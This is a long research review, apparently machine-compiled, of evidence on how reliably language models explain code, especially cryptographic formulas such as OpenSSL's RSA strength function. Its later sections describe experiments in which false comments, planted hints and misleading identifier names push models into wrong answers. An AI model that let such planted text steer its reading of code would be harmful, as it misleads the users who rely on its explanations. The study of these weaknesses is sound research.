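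The wording of the question probably contributed. Willison passes on Riley Goodside's warning that a model asked which of two queries is more efficient, and why, is extremely unlikely to reply that it doesn't matter. "Why does NIST subtract 4.69?" is also a leading question, because it presupposes a reason that NIST has not published.

Two years later, Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas (2024), in *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 399 multiple-choice questions about 60 short programs that GPT-3.5 had written. GPT-3.5 answered 69 per cent correctly and GPT-4 answered 88 per cent. Their scores fell to 55 and 70 per cent when they had to list the values that a variable takes as the program runs. Following a number through OpenSSL's function requires this skill.

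GPT-4 usually gave its answer first and its reasons afterwards. In 14 of its 47 wrong answers, the explanation started correctly but then became false in a way that supported the answer. For example, when asked where a loop ended, GPT-4 chose line 6, wrote that line 7 was inside the loop, and still concluded that the loop ended on line 6. Lehtinen and colleagues analysed only the explanations that came with wrong answers, so their study doesn't show how many right answers had bad reasons.

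### The grading of 540 comments

Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, selected 180 methods (the Java term for functions) from established open-source projects, favouring those with long comments by the original developers, and had three models write a new comment for each. The first author checked all 540 comments against the developers' comments, the code and any other methods the code called. The second author graded a subset separately, and the first author's labels matched the agreed result in 87 per cent of those cases.

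A comment counted as inaccurate if it contained even one false statement. At least half of the comments from StarCoder, an open model, were inaccurate, along with a third of those from GPT-3 and a fifth of those from GPT-4. Counting inaccurate comments can give a much higher error rate than counting false statements. If each comment made ten statements and each statement had a 98 per cent chance of being true, about 18 per cent of comments would contain an error.

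The model could not have avoided some of the errors by reading the code more carefully. In one case, the developers' comment limited a compression setting to four methods, but the code did not, and the model wrote that every method on a longer list would work. In other comments, the model referred to a method that did not exist or guessed wrongly what an object defined elsewhere contained.

The most troubling errors contradicted code that the model had been given. One closely resembles the OpenSSL case because it comes from a numerical routine, in this case for the gamma distribution. If the shape parameter is zero or negative, the routine returns "not a number", a special value for undefined results. The model correctly identified the parameter but wrote that the routine raises an error. A programmer who relied on this explanation would write code to catch an error that never occurs, and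 the undefined value would pass into later calculations.

Kang and colleagues also looked for an easy way to identify inaccurate comments. They tried nine existing signals on the 141 GPT-3 comments they could grade unambiguously. These included programs that detect mismatches between code and comments, measures of similarity to the developers' comments, and asking GPT-3 whether comment and code agreed. None had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy. A sample of 141 could miss a weak relationship, but a signal that weak would be of little use for filtering. Their own method, document testing, did better than these signals.

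### The October 2026 audit of GPT-5.4

*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. It used model-written explanations in a program that detects vulnerabilities, after first checking whether the explanations were true. The code was in C and C++ (OpenSSL is written in C). The model described each function from seven angles, with a separate prompt for each. The right-hand column below paraphrases GPT-5.4's answers for a small function in QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware. The function reads one element of an array and then moves its index forward.

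| Prompt | GPT-5.4 on the QEMU function |
|---|---|
| Data sources and data flow | The element it reads becomes the return value |
| Memory accesses and bounds | No visible check keeps the index within the array |
| Object lifetime and ownership | It allocates and releases nothing |
| Arithmetic and types | It adds one to the index, and the element may change type on the way out |
| Control flow | It follows a single path without branches or loops |
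| Shared state and concurrency | It reads and updates the index without a visible lock |
| File paths and external resources | It uses no files, commands or network |

The prompts barred GPT-5.4 from calling a function vulnerable, safe or exploitable, and the model received no information about whether the function had a recorded flaw. If a claim depended on code outside the function, the model had to list the missing information instead of guessing.

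Two reviewers each graded 210 explanations from each of two models, seven for each of 30 functions. One reviewer rated 205 of GPT-5.4's explanations fully correct (97.6 per cent) and the other rated 209 fully correct (99.5 per cent). They rated the rest partly correct. The other model was much smaller, with 32 billion parameters, and was distilled from DeepSeek's R1, meaning its developers trained it on R1's output. The two reviewers rated 122 and 138 of its explanations fully correct. Both models received the same prompts, so careful instructions alone do not explain GPT-5.4's result.

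The difference between GPT-4 in 2024 and GPT-5.4 in 2026 may not reflect only progress in the models, because the studies gave the models different instructions. Kang and colleagues gave their models a bare method and asked for a comment, then marked down wrong guesses about the developers' intentions and about code the model could not see. Trad and colleagues told their models not to make such guesses, which probably helped.

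Across both models, the reviewers gave the same correctness rating to 349 of the 420 explanations (83.1 per cent), even after reconsidering their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.501. At least 65 of the 71 remaining disagreements were about the smaller model's 210 explanations and at most six were about GPT-5.4's, so mediocre explanations seem to be much harder to grade than good ones.

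The sample is small, and Trad and colleagues chose its thirty functions to represent ten types of security weakness, such as memory errors and integer overflows. They chose none for its cryptography. Some of the prompts are also easy to answer for many functions. In three of the seven answers about the QEMU function, the main point is that something is absent. Prompts about memory, locks and files would likely lead to the same kind of answer for OpenSSL's strength function, which only does arithmetic.

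More importantly, all seven prompts cover only what the code visibly does, not where a constant comes from, which published formula the function implements or what its result means to a user. An explanation could pass this audit by correctly reporting that a line subtracts 1,229,455, without mentioning that the number stands for 4.69.

### Numerical and scientific code

No audit seems to have had people grade a large number of explanations of numerical code. Several studies of scientific software come close, but they don't measure accuracy.

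*CelloAI Benchmarks* (Atif, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written comments on particle physics code. Its main score measures whether a comment has an entry for every input and output. Most of the newer models scored between 0.91 and 0.97 out of 1, but a comment that described every input wrongly could score just as well. The paper also measured similarity to expert comments, and the best score was about 0.62, but Kang and colleagues found no significant link between that kind of similarity and accuracy. *LLM Benchmarking with LLaMA2* (2025) applies an even simpler test to a program that solves systems of equations. It reports that the model documented every argument and wrote 30 lines of documentation for 80 lines of code.

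In *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation*, Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues (2026) scored the accuracy of documentation that eight models wrote for a medical physics library. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 4.63 out of 5 and Llama 4 Scout received 3.02. However, the graders were four other language models. The overall ranking is also flawed because it multiplies a score by 1.2 if sections average between 100 and 200 words and by 0.7 if they average fewer than 50, whether or not the text is accurate.

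The formula for hallucinations (fabricated content) also seems to contradict the text around it. Ghrab and colleagues say Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinates little, citing its score of 3.52, and attribute GPT-4.1 nano's poor result to its score of 1.23, so a higher score must mean fewer hallucinations. But the printed formula rescales the score and subtracts it from one, which rewards low scores. Hallucinations carry little weight in the total, so this could hardly change the ranking much, but a fluent explanation of the formula would probably repeat the error.

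Other studies have also found model graders unreliable. Maharaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly whether summaries contained errors and got an F1 score of 0.28, on a scale where 1 means no missed errors and no false alarms. The score rose to 0.73 when their system had GPT-4o check the description of each named item separately. *Uncovering Code Insights* (2025) reports inconsistent results from a model that graded explanations in one step, and instead has the model list the claims before judging them. Model graders are still appealing because manual grading, according to *HalluJudge* (2026), is costly, subjective and difficult to reproduce at scale.

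*Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software* (2026) tests a related skill, rewriting formulas to reduce numerical error. Between 82.5 and 88.4 per cent of the models' rewrites preserved the structure of the original, but only 13 to 45.9 per cent were equivalent to it. Rewriting and explaining a formula both require the model to tell whether two expressions are equal, as with OpenSSL's single cube root and NIST's two powers.

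### Forty statements in a row

An annotation of OpenSSL's function could easily make 40 statements. On average, the two reviewers judged 98.6 per cent of GPT-5.4's statements to be right. If errors are independent, the chance that all 40 statements are right is 0.986^40, or about 57 per cent.

| Chance that each statement is right | All 10 right | All 40 right | All 100 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% (stricter reviewer) | 78% | 38% | 9% |
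| 98.6% (average) | 87% | 57% | 24% |
| 99.5% (more lenient reviewer) | 95% | 82% | 61% |

The reviewers' totals for GPT-5.4 differ by only four explanations, but that difference changes the figure in the middle column from 38 to 82 per cent. An audit has to be very large to measure the accuracy of long annotations reliably.

The calculation is also too pessimistic for the kind of statement that Trad and colleagues tested, because their reviewers graded whole explanations, each containing several statements. If a typical explanation made five statements, 40 statements would make up eight explanations, and all eight would be right 89 per cent of the time. The audit gives no rate to use in the formula for statements about the origin of a constant or the purpose of a check.

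Errors are also unlikely to be independent. Experts working for Maharaj and colleagues graded 9,933 descriptions of variables, functions and other named items in 411 summaries written by seven older open models. Only 303 descriptions (3.05 per cent) were wrong, but 31.6 per cent of the summaries contained at least one wrong description. With about 24 descriptions per summary, independent errors would have affected 53 per cent of the summaries. Instead, the errors clustered, averaging 2.3 in each of the 130 affected summaries. Some of this clustering may come from the counting method, since one false sentence can mention several items, but it matches the uneven pattern in Codex's explanations.

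When errors cluster, more annotations are free of errors, and the faulty ones contain more errors each. The average is unchanged, at 0.56 errors for every 40 statements when accuracy is 98.6 per cent. A reader who finds one wrong comment in an annotation therefore has reason to doubt the rest more than the average error rate would suggest.

### Accurate explanations and security verdicts

Trad and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped GPT-5.4 decide if code was vulnerable. The model judged 526 functions from the code alone and was right 68.3 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 65.4 per cent when it also received the seven explanations it had written for each function. The rate of false alarms was 8.5 per cent both times, so the drop came entirely from the model missing about 15 more vulnerable functions. That difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the explanations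 helped.

The QEMU function was vulnerable. QEMU's developers later fixed it by limiting the index to the size of the array, the check that was missing according to GPT-5.4's explanation. When given only the code, GPT-5.4 had classified the function as not vulnerable.

The explanations did contain useful information. Trad and colleagues found that a classifier trained on code and GPT-5.4's explanations was right 75.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.9 per cent for one trained on code alone. With the smaller model's explanations, accuracy was still 74.9 per cent, even though each reviewer had rated more than a third of those explanations less than fully correct.

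## Tests of how well models handle cryptography

In the October 2026 audit, GPT-5.4 described visible code almost perfectly. Someone who asks about OpenSSL's strength function may also want to know where the 1.923 comes from or what 112 bits of security means, and answering those questions takes some knowledge of cryptography. Researchers have tested models' knowledge of the subject with exam questions, puzzles, proofs and programming tasks, but most of the models they tested are now more than a year old.

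### Exam questions, puzzles and proofs

*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 puzzles from hacking contests and 30 proofs from university courses. The models date from December 2024 to mid-2025 and include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Task | Best model | Human experts | Who the experts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 97.8% (o3) | 94.1% (best of three) | Doctoral students with a textbook and a calculator |
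| Contest puzzles | 56.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 81.2% | The top ten entrants in each contest |
| Proofs | 85.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 94.0% | The top five scorers on each exam or assignment |

These human baselines are demanding, but the models had the advantage of three attempts at each puzzle and needed only one success. A contest puzzle hides a secret string, so a solver knows when an attempt has worked. Someone who asks a model three times why NIST subtracts 4.69 gets three explanations but no similar way to tell whether any of them is correct.

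The multiple-choice questions come closest to testing the background knowledge that an explanation needs, and even the weakest model got 84.4 per cent of them right. Models with that much textbook knowledge could still make arithmetic mistakes. One question gives an RSA key with the primes 11 and 17 and asks for the decryption of 44. The correct answer is 22. GPT-4.1 squared 44 to get 1,936, but gave the remainder after dividing by 187 as 65 instead of 66. The error carried through the rest of its calculation, and it chose "none of the above". Wang and colleagues did not allow the models a calculator for these questions. An assistant that can run code can avoid such mistakes, but only if it uses code for the arithmetic.

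In the contest puzzles the models could run programs. One puzzle that o3 solved encrypts the same message m twice with RSA, using a single modulus n but two public exponents, 71 and 101. An eavesdropper sees c₁ = m^71 and c₂ = m^101, both modulo n. Because 37 × 71 − 26 × 101 = 1, the eavesdropper can calculate

c₁^37 · c₂^(−26) = m^(2,627 − 2,626) = m (mod n)

and read the message without factoring anything. The attack works for a modulus of any length, including one that OpenSSL's function rates at 112 bits or more.

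Models did well on such textbook weaknesses and much worse on puzzles that needed several steps of fresh analysis. In one case, o4-mini-high tried an attack that works only if the secret number has few 1s in binary, without checking whether it did. Wang and colleagues call this an excessive reliance on pattern matching. This reliance could also lead a model to misread the rounding in the last line of OpenSSL's function when explaining it.

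Memorised solutions probably don't explain the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47% of the puzzles with official solutions online (40 of 85) and 68% of those without (44 of 65), although contest organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to hard puzzles.

The models showed gaps in understanding on the proofs that had not appeared on the exam questions. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from a truly random string. Several models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, proposed constructions such as writing the short string twice, and claimed that the result met the definition. Anyone can tell that output from a random string by comparing its two halves. On another problem, 15 of the 17 models built a correct encryption scheme, but none gave a complete proof that it was secure. Some proofs looked right at first glance but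 contained critical flaws, which made them hard for the experts to grade.

### Formal models and comments on them

A formal model describes a cryptographic scheme in a language that a verification tool can analyse. The tool can then search for attacks or prove that no attack of a certain kind exists. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 700 formal models in seven such languages for *CrypFormBench* and used them to test nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 48.7 points out of 100.

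That total combines very uneven results. When the language models wrote a formal model from a description in words, the tools could analyse 15 per cent of Claude's files and at most 7 per cent of any other model's. Eight of the nine language models scored zero at translating a file from one formal language to another. Files that run can also give misleading results, because a tool can report an insecure scheme as safe if the claims it should check are missing. DeepSeek-R1's translation of an authentication protocol left out such claims, along with the steps for receiving messages.

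Explaining an existing file looked far easier. In the interpretation task, a model summarises a scheme and adds comments to its code, and GPT-4o scored 94.1. Of all the tests in this section, this task is the most like a line-by-line annotation, but its score does not directly measure whether the comments are true:

score = 0.3 × similarity of the summary + 0.3 × similarity of the comments + 0.4 × performance of the commented file in the tool

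Li and colleagues measured similarity by having another model convert each text and a human-checked reference into lists of numbers, and then comparing the lists. The last term penalises comments that break the file, but false comments are no more likely to do that than true ones. Similarity can contribute at most 60 to the score. Grok-3 scored 49.6, practically all of it from similarity, even though almost none of its commented files ran.

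Li and colleagues inspected 20 high-similarity texts by hand and found that the participants, messages and security goals were generally right. This gives the measure some support, but the sample is small. Even if all 20 had been perfect, an error rate of up to about 14 per cent among the other high-similarity texts would be consistent with that result. They also report a file for which Llama 4's comments scored 0.975 for similarity, while its summary scored 0.019 and was wrong.

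### Spotting misuse of cryptographic libraries

Programmers often use a sound cryptographic library in an unsafe way, for example by choosing an outdated cipher. Masood and Vargas Martin (2025), in *Beyond Rules*, tested whether four models from 2024 can detect such misuse. GPT-4o-mini caught 141 of the 144 misuses in one collection of Java programs and all 477 in another. It also flagged all 535 safe programs, so the only three programs it cleared, out of 1,156, each contained a misuse.

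The F1 score, the usual summary statistic, does not show this. On the first collection, GPT-4o-mini scored 87.6 per cent, ahead of 84.8 per cent for CryptoGuard, a rule-based checker. But 144 of the 181 programs contain a misuse, so a checker that always answered "misuse" would have scored 88.6 per cent. On the second collection, CryptoGuard missed 40 misuses but cleared 471 of the 498 safe programs.

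Masood and Vargas Martin attribute the false alarms to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to recommend good practice even when nothing is wrong. However, the model was good at recognising disguised misuses, such as code that builds the name of the weak cipher DES by taking "AES" and replacing the A with a D. It flagged all 29 misuses in a collection of such tricks, but it also flagged the only safe program.

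The same study rated whether the models' advice was actionable, but this rating did not test whether their explanations were correct. An answer counted as actionable if it contained a word such as "should", "must" or "not", so the false statement "DES is not insecure" would pass. By this measure, 83 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's answers on the second collection were actionable, even though more than half of the programs needed no correction.

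In *Automated Code Annotation with LLMs for Establishing TEE Boundaries*, Gadey, Götz and colleagues (2026) report an F1 score of 98.4 per cent on cryptographic C code, but their annotations only mark each line as security-sensitive or not and don't explain what the code does.

### Writing cryptographic code

A model can be good at explaining cryptographic code but bad at writing it, or vice versa. Most of the recent error rates are for writing. In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) had seven models write Python programs for 150 tasks, each worded in three ways: one encouraged an unsafe shortcut, one gave no security advice and one asked for good practice. The newest models, including GPT-5.1, came out in late 2025. The table shows the share of programs with at least one detected weakness.

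| Model | Secure wording | Neutral wording | Unsafe wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 71.7% | 74.2% | 76.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.2% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 73.7% | 73.6% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.0% | 68.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 51.3% | 53.7% | 62.9% |

Asking for secure code helped surprisingly little. Models often avoided the mistake that the prompt named and made a different one.

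The absolute rates deserve some caution. GPT-4o judged the programs, and its accuracy was about 86 per cent on a sample of 210 that people checked. A program counted as vulnerable if it had even one of 58 types of weakness, which range from a secret key written into the code to a password that stays in memory longer than necessary. Longer programs also give a judge more to find, which may be why Qwen, a small model, did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Manolov and colleagues did not test this.

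A newer model, GPT-5.5, did better, but 36.6 per cent of its 1,019 valid Java programs still misused a security interface, according to *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026). The study detected no misuse in the model's programs for digital signatures or public-key encryption, but found substantial problems in those that derive or store keys.

Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder on two standard encryption methods, AES-256-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305. Only 56 of the models' 240 programs compiled, which a Rust program must do before it can run. An automatic checker found vulnerabilities in 32 of the 56, or 57 per cent. All 32 had the same medium-severity problem, careless error handling, and only two also had a critical flaw, so the results are less serious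 than the 57 per cent figure suggests. One of those two had its key written into the code, and the other encrypted twice with the same nonce, a number that must never repeat under one key.

One prompt in this study told the model to answer three questions before writing any code, including what the method's most critical security requirement is. Elsayed and colleagues write that models answered correctly and still failed at the code, but they give no scores for the answers. Only 4 of 60 programs compiled with this prompt, compared with 21 of 60 after a bare request. The models ran at the least random setting, so the ten programs for each combination of model, method and prompt were probably nearly identical. The result still fits the idea that a model can state a rule correctly without being able to apply it.

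Elsayed and colleagues also seem to have made the kind of mistake this report is about. They give `generate_nonce()` as an example of a function that models invented, but their own security-focused prompt recommends a function of that name, and the program that reused a nonce compiled with a call to it. Some of the supposedly invented functions may therefore be real ones that the models called incorrectly.

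### Debugging and new attacks

Experts who use stronger models on real problems report much better results. Valsorda, who writes cryptographic code for the Go programming language, describes one case in *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography* (publicised by Willison, 2025). Valsorda had implemented ML-DSA, a NIST signature standard, but the program rejected valid signatures. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found the cause within minutes using the model Opus 4.1. The program was extracting the high-order bits of a value that had already been reduced to its high-order bits.

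Valsorda then restored an older version with two bugs he had already fixed. In one, the constants for 1 and −1 in Montgomery form were wrong. This form stores each number multiplied by a fixed factor, much as OpenSSL's function multiplies by 2^18, so a wrong constant is just as hard to recognise by eye. Claude Code found this bug faster than Valsorda, who had needed an hour or two. It then stopped, although the tests still failed. In a new session it found the other bug, a value that was 32 bits long instead of 32 bytes.

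This is probably the closest field evidence to the OpenSSL case, since it involves scaled constants in unfamiliar numerical code. It covers three bugs and one programmer, who discloses that Anthropic had given him a free subscription. The agent could also run tests against known correct signatures, which would expose a wrong theory, whereas a user who asks what 4.69 means has no such test. Valsorda threw away the agent's first fix and argues that there is no need to trust a model used only to find the bug.

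By July 2026 a model had gone well beyond debugging. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature scheme, and the other improves on known attacks against a shortened version of AES. Neither attack affects systems in use. The failures of 2025 models on lattice puzzles are therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

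These attacks took far more effort than a model typically spends on an explanation. According to Willison (2026), Mythos Preview worked on one of the problems for 60 hours, at an estimated cost of about $100,000, and people intervened mainly to tell it not to give up. The HAWK result is easier for others to check than the AES result. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. A machine-checked proof can help verify it, but experts may still have to confirm that the proof proves the right statement.

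An explanation of a security formula is more like the AES result, except that usually nobody checks the explanation. The user pastes the code into a model, often a cheap one or one set to answer quickly, and reads the first reply. None of these tests and cases grades explanations of security formulas directly, so they don't show how often that reply is right. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of model matters. o3 solved 49.3 per cent of the contest puzzles, and the smaller o3-mini solved 30.7 per cent.

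On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies do not name the algorithms in the statement, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods, so outsiders cannot examine the models' reasoning.

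The announcement leaves open whether anyone now has a faster attack on RSA than the number field sieve, on which NIST's formula is based. In an explanation of OpenSSL's function, it is still defensible to describe 112 bits as the work of the best published attack. A comment that no faster attack exists would be unsupported, because neither the formula nor any model trained on public sources can establish that.

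## Experiments with misleading names and comments

A model that knows the number field sieve formula can still misread code that implements it. In OpenSSL's function, for example, anyone who relies on the name `log_e` will describe that constant wrongly. Researchers can test how much a model relies on names by changing only the names or comments in a program and asking the model the same question about both versions.

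Changing a program's comments or renaming a variable everywhere it appears doesn't affect what the program computes. If someone replaced `log_e` with `x7` throughout, the function would still return 80 bits for a 1,024-bit key. A model that relied only on what the code computes would give the same answer for both versions, apart from random variation, so a consistent difference shows that the names or comments affected the answer.

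In most of these experiments, the model has to give a program's output instead of an explanation, because a computer can mark outputs. The results are therefore indirect evidence about explanations, although a model that cannot follow a calculation is unlikely to explain it reliably.

### False comments and hints

In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to predict the output of short Python programs. Of the 1,279 questions, 800 used synthetic programs and 479 used solutions that people had submitted to LeetCode, a programming practice site. The researchers altered the programs in several ways and ran each altered version to confirm that it still worked. GPT-4o wrote the false comments and hints, and the researchers checked that they were false.

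| Change to the program | Average drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Neutral names, such as `Var_1` | 4.6 |
| Conditions rewritten in an equivalent but roundabout form | 1.6 |
| Irrelevant code added | 6.5 |
| False comments on individual steps | 13.5 |
| False messages in print statements | 13.3 |
| A plausible but false hint about the result | 11.1 |

Neutral names lowered scores by only 2.4 points on the synthetic programs, whose functions were already all called `f`, but by 8.2 points on the LeetCode programs, whose functions had meaningful names.

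The models differed much more than the averages suggest. On the LeetCode programs, false comments lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 66.0 to 31.7 per cent, while false hints lowered it by 12.9 points. False comments lowered the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only 7.1 points, but false hints lowered it from 73.8 to 41.8 per cent. Testing either model with only one kind of false text would have given misleading results.

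In these tests the models had to answer immediately. When they could reason step by step first, their average loss across several kinds of change fell from 23 to 14 per cent of the original accuracy, and their loss from false hints fell from 20 to 6 per cent. Larger models also lost less accuracy. Llama 3.1 lost 23 per cent with 8 billion parameters and 16 per cent with 405 billion. Newer versions were usually more robust, though Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 31 per cent and its predecessor lost 18.

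Telling a model to ignore the comments made little difference when it answered immediately. The instruction raised GPT-4o's accuracy on LeetCode programs with false comments from 45.7 to 45.9 per cent, far below the 64.5 per cent it achieved without the false comments. The instruction helped more when models reasoned step by step. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 70.2 to 82.1 per cent, still below its 92.1 per cent on the original programs.

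Lam and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. False hints lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the LeetCode programs only from 99.8 to 99.2 per cent, but the model wrote almost three times as much text. More reasoning did not help OpenAI's o3-mini, which lost 19.6 points at its low-effort setting and 28.4 at its high-effort setting. In one extreme case, another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, worked out the correct output, rechecked it repeatedly because it conflicted with the hint, and eventually wrote "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

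### Names taken from unrelated code

Neutral names remove information from a program without adding anything false. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of neutral and misleading names. Their test framework, Face/Off, replaces the names in a function with either placeholders such as `func0` and `var0` or names from a randomly chosen, unrelated program.

In the most informative test, each model received a function and two descriptions, one of that function and one of the program that the misleading names came from. The table shows how often each model chose the right description.

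| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Names from unrelated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models did almost as well with neutral names as with the original ones, so they could recognise the functions from the code alone. With misleading names, the same models chose the wrong description 21 to 27 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that the false names misled them, since removing the real names had barely affected their accuracy. The fourth model, GPT-3.5, did little better than a coin toss.

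Summaries also shifted towards what the names suggested. They resembled the description of the unrelated program more than a random description, but still resembled the right description most. In one example, from a code-completion test, GPT-3.5 received the start of a function that calculates the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean. It completed the function correctly when the names were neutral. When the function was called `even_odd_count`, it instead wrote code that counts odd and even numbers, although the one line of calculation it had received divides a sum by a count.

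The scores for summaries are weaker evidence than the choice between descriptions because they measure how many words a summary shares with the developers' description. Shen and colleagues also scrambled the order of everything in the programs, so that the code no longer made sense. GPT-3.5's summaries of the scrambled programs scored 15.0, the same as its summaries of intact programs with neutral names, so the scores are a poor measure of whether a summary is true.

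The researchers then tried to reduce the effect by warning the larger models that names might have changed, showing them examples, and telling them to substitute neutral names before answering. Some scores improved, but they remained lower with misleading names than with the original ones. The researchers also fine-tuned, or further trained, smaller models on code with neutral names. This raised the summary score of one model, CodeT5, from 11.7 to 15.0 with misleading names but lowered it from 22.6 to 20.9 with the original names. The drop is unsurprising because the original names contained useful information.

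Misleading names had little effect on accuracy when the code made the answer clear. In a separate test, three models had to identify a variable's type, such as a number or a list, from code that determined it. Giving the variable a misleading name changed each model's accuracy by less than 3 points, and GPT-4o mini did slightly better with the misleading name.

All the larger models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the best current models would probably make the same mistakes less often.

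### A comparison with student programmers

People also use names as clues. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared small models with 50 computer science undergraduates from an earlier study. The students predicted the output of short Python and JavaScript functions in five versions, from the original to heavily obfuscated code. In two of the versions, an obfuscation tool had flattened the control flow by splitting the code into blocks and adding a mechanism that chooses which block runs next.

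| Version | All students | Most experienced students | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% | 40.5% | 63.8% |
| Meaningless names | 38.7% | 44.0% | 64.2% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 55.6% | 51.8% |
| Flattened control flow | 34.2% | 40.0% | 57.0% |
| Meaningless names and flattened control flow | 31.1% | 37.5% | 56.2% |

The best model was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters. Like most models in the Face/Off test, it still did well without meaningful names but did worse with misleading ones, which lowered its score by 12 points.

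The most experienced students apparently did better with misleading names (15 correct answers out of 27) than with the original ones (17 out of 42), but the difference could easily be chance. Le and colleagues suggest that these students relied on the structure of the code instead of the names. That could explain why misleading names did not hurt the students' results, but not why they would improve them.

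The study also looked for wrong answers that models gave with high confidence. It counted confidence as high when the average probability that a model assigned to each piece of its answer was well above that model's usual level. For code with misleading names, 8 of 80 answers (10 per cent) were both wrong and highly confident when the new names were far in meaning from the originals and the model's uncertainty was concentrated on the names. When neither of these was true, the figure was 10 of 202 (5 per cent). The counts are small, so the evidence is limited.

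In a broader comparison, replacing meaningless names with misleading ones had no consistent effect on the models' confidence in their wrong answers, which fell on 26 of 50 tasks and rose on the other 24. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that misleading names cause errors than that they make models overconfident. It tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Tests of frontier models

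There is less evidence about the most capable models, but it is more encouraging. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a program that simulates objects repelling each other but contains wrong names, such as `attraction` for the strength of the repulsion. When the code was readable, Opus 4.6 corrected the wrong names in every test, in one case by following the plus and minus signs in the calculation. False comments had no effect on its analysis.

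When Guzmán Lorenzo heavily obfuscated the code and asked Opus 4.6 to restore a readable version, however, the model kept the wrong names in every run with the basic prompt. In 15 of 17 runs that kept a wrong name, it also described the operation correctly in a comment or in the surrounding text, so a line could define a variable called `attraction` next to a comment about repulsion. Asking it to check each name against the mathematics did not help, but when asked to write a fresh implementation, it kept the wrong names in at most one run out of five.

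Keeping the names is defensible when trying to recover the original source, so this may not be a failure to understand the code. Guzmán Lorenzo designed, ran and scored the experiment alone, used two programs, and ran each test on readable code only once. Those tests are still the more relevant ones here because OpenSSL's function is readable.

A drop in scores after renaming can also come from the way a test is marked. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (*ALIAS*, 2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 to write formal descriptions of how systems behave, in the language TLA+. Replacing the names in the tasks with random strings lowered the share of correct answers from 28 to 18 per cent for Opus 4.8 and from 9 to 7 per cent for GPT-5. But the automatic marking required exact names that the models often had not been given. In one task, an answer failed if it did not define a property called `Bvwcdylhaazalut`,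 which the model's instructions never mentioned. When the researchers marked the answers by behaviour, ignoring names, the drop shrank to about 3 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and to zero for GPT-5.

These tasks involve writing rather than explaining, but they are a reason to be cautious about the older results. The Face/Off test with two descriptions avoids the problem because it has a fixed right answer, but the Face/Off summary scores don't, since they are based on shared words.

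Relying on names is also usually sensible, because most programmers choose names that describe what the code does. Most names in OpenSSL's function, such as `c1_923`, are accurate. A model that ignored every name would avoid the mistake about `log_e`, but it would have to infer that 504,102 represents 1.923.

### Recalling the textbook version

A model can also explain code wrongly for reasons unrelated to names. The next table gives invented examples for OpenSSL's function, each with an experiment that could isolate the cause.

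| Possible cause | Example of a wrong comment | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on names | `log_e` is a natural logarithm | Change the name |
| Recall of the textbook version | The code raises the logarithm to the power 2/3 | Change the code so that it differs from the textbook |
| A slip in arithmetic | `0x07b126` equals 504,118 | Give the model a calculator |
| Wording that does not reflect certainty | NIST derived 4.69 from the number field sieve | Compare confidence with accuracy over many statements |

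Strictly speaking, overconfident wording does not cause an error but makes it harder for a reader to notice.

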